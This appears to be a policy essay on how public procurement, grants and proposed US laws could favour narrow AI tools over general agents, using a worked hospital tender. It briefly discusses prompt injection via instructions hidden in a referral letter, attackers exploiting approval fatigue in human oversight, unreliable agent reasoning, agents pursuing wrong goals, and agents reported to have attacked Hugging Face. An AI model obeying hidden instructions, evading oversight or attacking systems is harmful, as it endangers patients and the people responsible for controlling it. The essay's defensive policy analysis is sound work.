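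Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. These statements concern human control and don't mention narrow systems or limits on building general agents, so a general agent that asks an officer for approval would be consistent with all of them.

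The American government doesn't appear to be moving toward Tegmark's standards either. In September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. For now, a government that wants to favour tools should assume its rivals won't follow, and choose purchases that make sense anyway.

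### Where public money could change what companies build

Public buyers have the most influence over weapons, because hardly anyone else is allowed to buy them. If the Pentagon refused to buy armed drones that attack without a person's approval, American manufacturers would build them differently. But governments are also less willing to slow down weapons than any other AI system, since a drone that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. An agreement between rival governments would therefore make more difference for weapons than for hospital systems.

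Medical imaging looks more promising. Public health services treat many of the patients, hold their follow-up records and can decide which products doctors use. A developer that meets their requirements can also sell to private hospitals. Public money for trials could bring products to market for diseases that companies now neglect.

In the sciences, public data may matter more than public computers. AlphaFold and ECMWF's forecasting model both learned from data that governments had mostly paid to collect. A government could pay for the measurements that a specialised model in another field would need, which would give companies a reason to build it. Public money could also support proof tools and independent testing, where a few million dollars would make a noticeable difference.

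Tax offices, courts and benefits agencies are an intermediate case. Only governments do this work, so they can decide how the software for it is designed. But that software will probably run on a general model, so public money could mainly change the controls around the model, such as which records it can open and when an official has to approve an action.

Western governments have little influence over office assistants, coding agents and the leading models beyond choosing what their own staff use. They spend too little on these products, and private demand is too strong. The Chinese state could probably do more, since it provides a larger share of the investment, but its current plan encourages agents.

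Western governments could gain influence over AI if the investment boom ends. Fitzgerald calculates that the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent in a year, to $62 billion. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027. If investors lost patience, public contracts that now look trivial could become worth competing for, which would give more influence to governments with good projects ready.

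## How could a preference for narrow tools be written into grants and contracts?

To apply a preference for narrow tools to a stack of bids, an official needs to know what to measure, who should measure it, and what to tell a supplier that loses. Purchasing law also limits how the preference can be worded. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which covers the United States, the EU and Britain, requires buyers to describe their needs by performance and function, rather than by design, where they can. A requirement that a tool "can't alter a patient's record" describes a function, so it is easier to test, and to defend if a losing bidder sues, than a requirement that the tool be "narrow", which describes a design.

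For software that acts, grants and contracts could use Hong and colleagues' definition of a domain-specific agent as one that has a fixed range of tasks and can reach only the tools those tasks need. Their airline booking agent qualifies because it can't access the internet or run arbitrary code, while Claude Code, which can do both, counts as general-purpose. An official can check the agent's list of permissions, which stays the same whatever the supplier calls the product.

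### Five ways to spend the money

A research council can limit a call for proposals to one field, such as spotting crop disease in photographs. Kerry and Mishra mention the EU's work on industrial automation and Canada's on farming and mining as examples of governments already thinking this way. The council should test the finished system on data the team never saw and check that it runs without a general model. This condition should cover only what applicants deliver, because they will use general models to write their code and it would be unreasonable to forbid that. Crop disease specialists can judge whether the problem matters, but the review panel also needs an engineer who can recognise a general model under a new name.

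An agency can reserve a share of the marks in a tender for limits on what a system can do. Somebody then has to test those limits on the version the supplier will deliver, rather than rely on the brochure. Large agencies could do this themselves, but a small hospital would need an outside laboratory.

The rule of technological parsimony makes an agency justify buying a general system where a narrow one would do. The agency has to state its minimum need before it sees any bids, then measure whether a narrow product meets it. The easiest way to abuse the rule is to describe the need so broadly ("answers any question from staff") that only a general agent qualifies. A reviewer outside the buying department, with more technical knowledge than the officials who granted Ada waivers, should check both the stated need and the agency's reasons for buying a general system. Publishing the reasons would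 also help, because suppliers of narrow tools have a strong motive to read them.

A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it passes a stated test. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation made such a pledge, committing $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Those vaccines were already well advanced in development, so the pledge probably did more to expand production than to spur invention.

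Suppose a program that finds early pancreatic cancer on scans would cost £12 million to develop and has a 40 per cent chance of passing the test. To break even on average, a company needs the promised orders to bring in £30 million above its other costs (12 divided by 0.4). Grants would cost the government the same on average, since it would pay for 2.5 attempts per success. But with a promise of orders, a company that fails loses its own money, so it has good reason to drop a hopeless project early. However, a small firm may not have £12 million to risk. The promise also commits the government to buying whatever passes, so a body that neither buys nor sells the product should write and run the test.

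Public datasets and test sites are useful for all of these policies. For medical scans, the data should cover different hospitals, machines and groups of patients, and include follow-up that shows who was really ill. An independent custodian has to check that they do, keep some of the data secret for testing, and limit how often each company can take the test, because a company that submits 200 slightly different versions will probably find one that does well by luck. Open data alone don't favour narrow systems, because developers of general models can train on them too. But without the secret test data, officials would have trouble checking any of the claims the other policies depend on, so those data are probably the best thing to pay for first.

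All this takes people who can run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal plan that would make purchases depend on safety assessments, and warns that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. Narrow tools would be harder for a government to assess itself, since hundreds of small companies may each sell one or two. It would probably have to accredit outside testing laboratories, and it should pay them itself so that suppliers can't shop around for a lenient one.

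### A hospital tender with three bids

Suppose a hospital scans 60,000 patients a year, and 1,800 of them have something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain. Radiologists read every scan, and the hospital wants software that moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. Ranking an urgent scan too low delays the diagnosis, but a radiologist still reads the scan.

Three companies bid. The first offers a specialised model, trained only on scans, that returns an urgency score. The second offers a general model instructed to discuss only urgency. The third offers a general agent that uses a specialised scan reader as one of its tools and can also message the ward, book follow-up appointments and draft reports.

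The hospital tests all three systems on past scans that no bidder has seen. A bid's accuracy score is the percentage of urgent scans that its system puts in the first tenth of the queue. Staff score how much each system would help with other work, and cheaper bids get more points for price.

An outside laboratory then runs ten pass-or-fail checks on each system, worth ten points each. The checks include whether the system can change a record, send a message or reach the internet, whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter, and whether the supplier can replace the model without the hospital's consent. The specialised model passes nine checks, failing only the one on replacement. The restricted general model passes six and the agent passes two.

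An ordinary rule for scoring bids gives 60 per cent of the marks to accuracy, 20 per cent to the system's ability to do other work, and 20 per cent to price. The alternative rule gives 20 per cent to limits on what the system can do, and reduces the other shares to 48, 16 and 16 per cent.

| | Specialised model | Restricted general model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 70 | 85 |
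| Help with other work | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Price | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Limits | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Total under the ordinary rule | 74 | 72 | **81** |
| Total with a fifth of the marks for limits | **77.2** | 69.6 | 68.8 |

The agent wins under the ordinary rule because it helps with so much else, although it is slightly worse at the job the hospital advertised. Giving marks for limits moves it to last place. The size of the share matters, though. If limits count for a share w of the marks, the specialised model beats the agent when:

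74(1 − w) + 90w > 81(1 − w) + 20w

That is true when w is more than 1/11, about 9 per cent. With a share of 5 per cent, the hospital would pay for ten laboratory checks on each bid and still buy the agent.

If narrowness carries a large share of the marks, a much less accurate tool can win. At 20 per cent, the specialised model would still win if it put only 75 per cent of urgent scans near the front. The agent manages 85 per cent, so 180 more urgent patients a year would wait further back in the queue. The hospital should therefore reject any bid that is more than, say, five percentage points less accurate than the best one before adding up the marks. With the scores in the table, that would exclude the restricted general model.

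Under a duty to justify, the hospital would not have to add anything up. If it had declared beforehand that it needed 85 per cent of urgent scans near the front of the queue, the specialised model would meet that need, and anyone who wanted the agent would have to explain in writing why the hospital needed the extra help.

The agent's supplier can also change its bid. Suppose it removes the agent's power to send messages and book appointments, and gives the hospital control over updates, so that the product passes eight checks. The product's score for other work falls from 90 to 70, but its total rises to 77.6, just ahead of the specialised model. The hospital again buys a general system, though one that can do much less without a person. That seems a good result for the hospital, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped the tender would turn developers away from general agents, because the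 company can still sell the unrestricted version elsewhere. To keep the general system from winning, the hospital would have to give marks for narrowness itself, and it would have no safety test to justify those marks when the supplier complained.

### Getting round the rules

The most common problem will probably be products that are still sold as narrow tools after a general model has been built into them, often without any intent to deceive. According to Kerry and Mishra, business surveys show generative tools taking over work that specialised systems used to do, including facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. Companies are also increasingly using generative AI to access their remaining specialised systems. A fraud detector that an agency bought in 2024 may well contain a general model by 2027 under the same name. Since restrictions on a general model are often easy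 to undo, the contract should name the model, require notice before the supplier changes it, and let the agency repeat its checks and end the contract if the product fails them.

A supplier could also divide an agent into a dozen modules that each look narrow, and sell the program that coordinates them under a separate contract, so the agency has to test the modules and the program together. An agency may also get an agent without a tender, if its office software supplier switches one on in the existing subscription at no extra charge. The rule therefore has to cover major new features as well as new purchases.

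Even when everyone complies honestly, an agency can end up with more small systems than it can look after. Suppose a hospital has 30 narrow products, and each supplier has a 5 per cent chance each year of closing or dropping the product. The hospital would lose an average of 1.5 products a year, and at least one in nearly four years out of five. If every product has two updates a year and each takes ten working days to retest, that is 600 days of work, or almost three full-time employees. One general system would be easier to manage, but a fault in it could affect every department at once. Hospitals can share test results to reduce the work of retesting. Each bid should include the cost of that work, because otherwise narrow products look cheaper than they are.

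Safety requirements also tend to favour established companies. If certification costs £400,000, a supplier with 200 hospital customers can recover it by charging each of them £2,000, while a newcomer with four customers would have to charge £100,000. The established company may also have helped to write the standard, which can then describe its own product. Public money for testing would remove most of the newcomer's disadvantage, and requirements that specify results allow products that work differently.

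### Judging the use and building resilience

Many critics think officials should focus on how people use an AI system rather than what type it is. The best-known basis for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that people should stay in control of AI, and they describe it as a tool, but they don't think control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt them all take time, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs during that time.

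Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

On this approach, the hospital should work out what happens when the software is wrong, whatever type it is. A general model does little harm if it summarises the canteen menu badly but can kill somebody if it changes a drug dose, and a preference based on type treats the two purchases alike. The hospital would do better to spend money on a quick way back to the old queue, on staff who can still run that queue by hand, and perhaps on a second supplier. This argument is persuasive for most public purchases. The ten checks in the invented tender already largely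 follow it, since most concern what a system could do in that hospital.

The argument is weaker for general agents that do harm before anyone adopts them. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices gives them time to adapt, but OpenAI was still testing internally the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

A modest preference in a tender is a mild intervention, so an agency could use both approaches. It could first judge how the system will be used, then give marks for limits on what the system can do only where a mistake would matter. A hospital's purchasing office can't settle the remaining disagreement over whether governments should also try to slow down general agents elsewhere.

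### Demanding safeguards from any agent

Agencies will buy agents for some jobs under almost any rule. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents, based on developers' practices, research and guidance from several governments. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the invented hospital.

| Principle | What it requires | Example for the hospital |
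|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the permissions that the current task needs | It can open new scans but not the rest of the record |
| Traceable identity | Each agent shows who it is and on whose authority it acts | It doesn't log in with a doctor's password |
| Auditability | A record of actions that nobody can secretly alter | Staff can look up every change to the queue |
| Validated deployment | Tests that suit the agent's autonomy and setting | It runs for two months without affecting patients |
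| Adversarial resilience | Resistance to attacks, and recovery from them | It ignores instructions hidden in a referral letter |
| Multi-agent stability | Safe behaviour when agents interact | Testers run it together with the bed-booking agent |
| Runtime assurance | Continued checks that it behaves as it did when tested | A separate program raises an alarm if the rankings drift |
| Interruptibility | People can stop it and undo its actions, and it can't interfere | One switch restores the order in which scans arrived |
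| Legibility | People can understand why it acted | It marks the part of the image that looked urgent |
| Human oversight | People decide at defined points | A radiologist confirms before it moves a scan down |

The strongest argument for this approach is that it covers the products suppliers now sell, and many of the safeguards already exist. OpenAI's Codex agents, for example, run in isolation, with network access off unless someone turns it on. Officials in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU recommend similar measures, so a supplier could meet one set of requirements and sell in many countries.

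A hospital can't buy all ten principles ready-made, however. For least privilege, Bengio and colleagues expect the developer to build the permission checks, the cloud company to isolate the agent, and the organisation using it to decide which actions need fresh approval. Some principles are also much less mature than others. Engineers have limited permissions on ordinary computers for decades, but keeping groups of agents stable is still a research problem.

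Human oversight tends to weaken when people see too many requests for confirmation and start to approve them without looking. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this. Anthropic's data are a little more encouraging. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less. An agent's written reasoning isn't fully reliable either, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

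The biggest gap, which the companion report acknowledges, is that its safeguards don't address an agent that works as designed but pursues the wrong goals. They are meant for agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused. Many supporters of tool AI worry most about the case left out. Some of the safeguards, especially tight permissions, would still help with it, but they wouldn't solve it.

These principles fit well with a preference for tools. A program that only returns an urgency score meets most of them with little extra work, since it sends no messages that anyone would have to trace or reverse. The supplier of an agent has to build every safeguard and show that it works. If all bidders must meet the same standard at their own expense, tools get a price advantage and no official has to define "narrow".

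### Regulating the most capable models directly

Contract terms bind only companies that want public money, but three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would bind the developers of the most advanced models whoever their customers are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

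Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Under a July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would license those organisations, and the rules would cover developers above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

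The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

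For preventing a catastrophe, a law that sets a threshold for computing power is much better than a tender. The most capable models come from a handful of companies that sell mostly to private customers, so government tenders have limited influence on them. A computing threshold is also far easier to apply than a definition of narrowness, and a law can cover a company's own tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

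But none of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. That act's emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, by which time developers will have replaced today's models several times. Thresholds based on size would also miss some dangerous narrow tools, such as a protein-design model that a university laboratory trains cheaply. The agency that funds the laboratory would have to control access to the model through the conditions of its grant.

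A law of this kind and a preference for tools therefore cover different systems, and a government could have both. The evaluators inside the companies could also share their findings with public buyers, who would otherwise have to repeat much of the testing. A hospital can put the ten checks and a minimum accuracy into its next tender without waiting for Congress.
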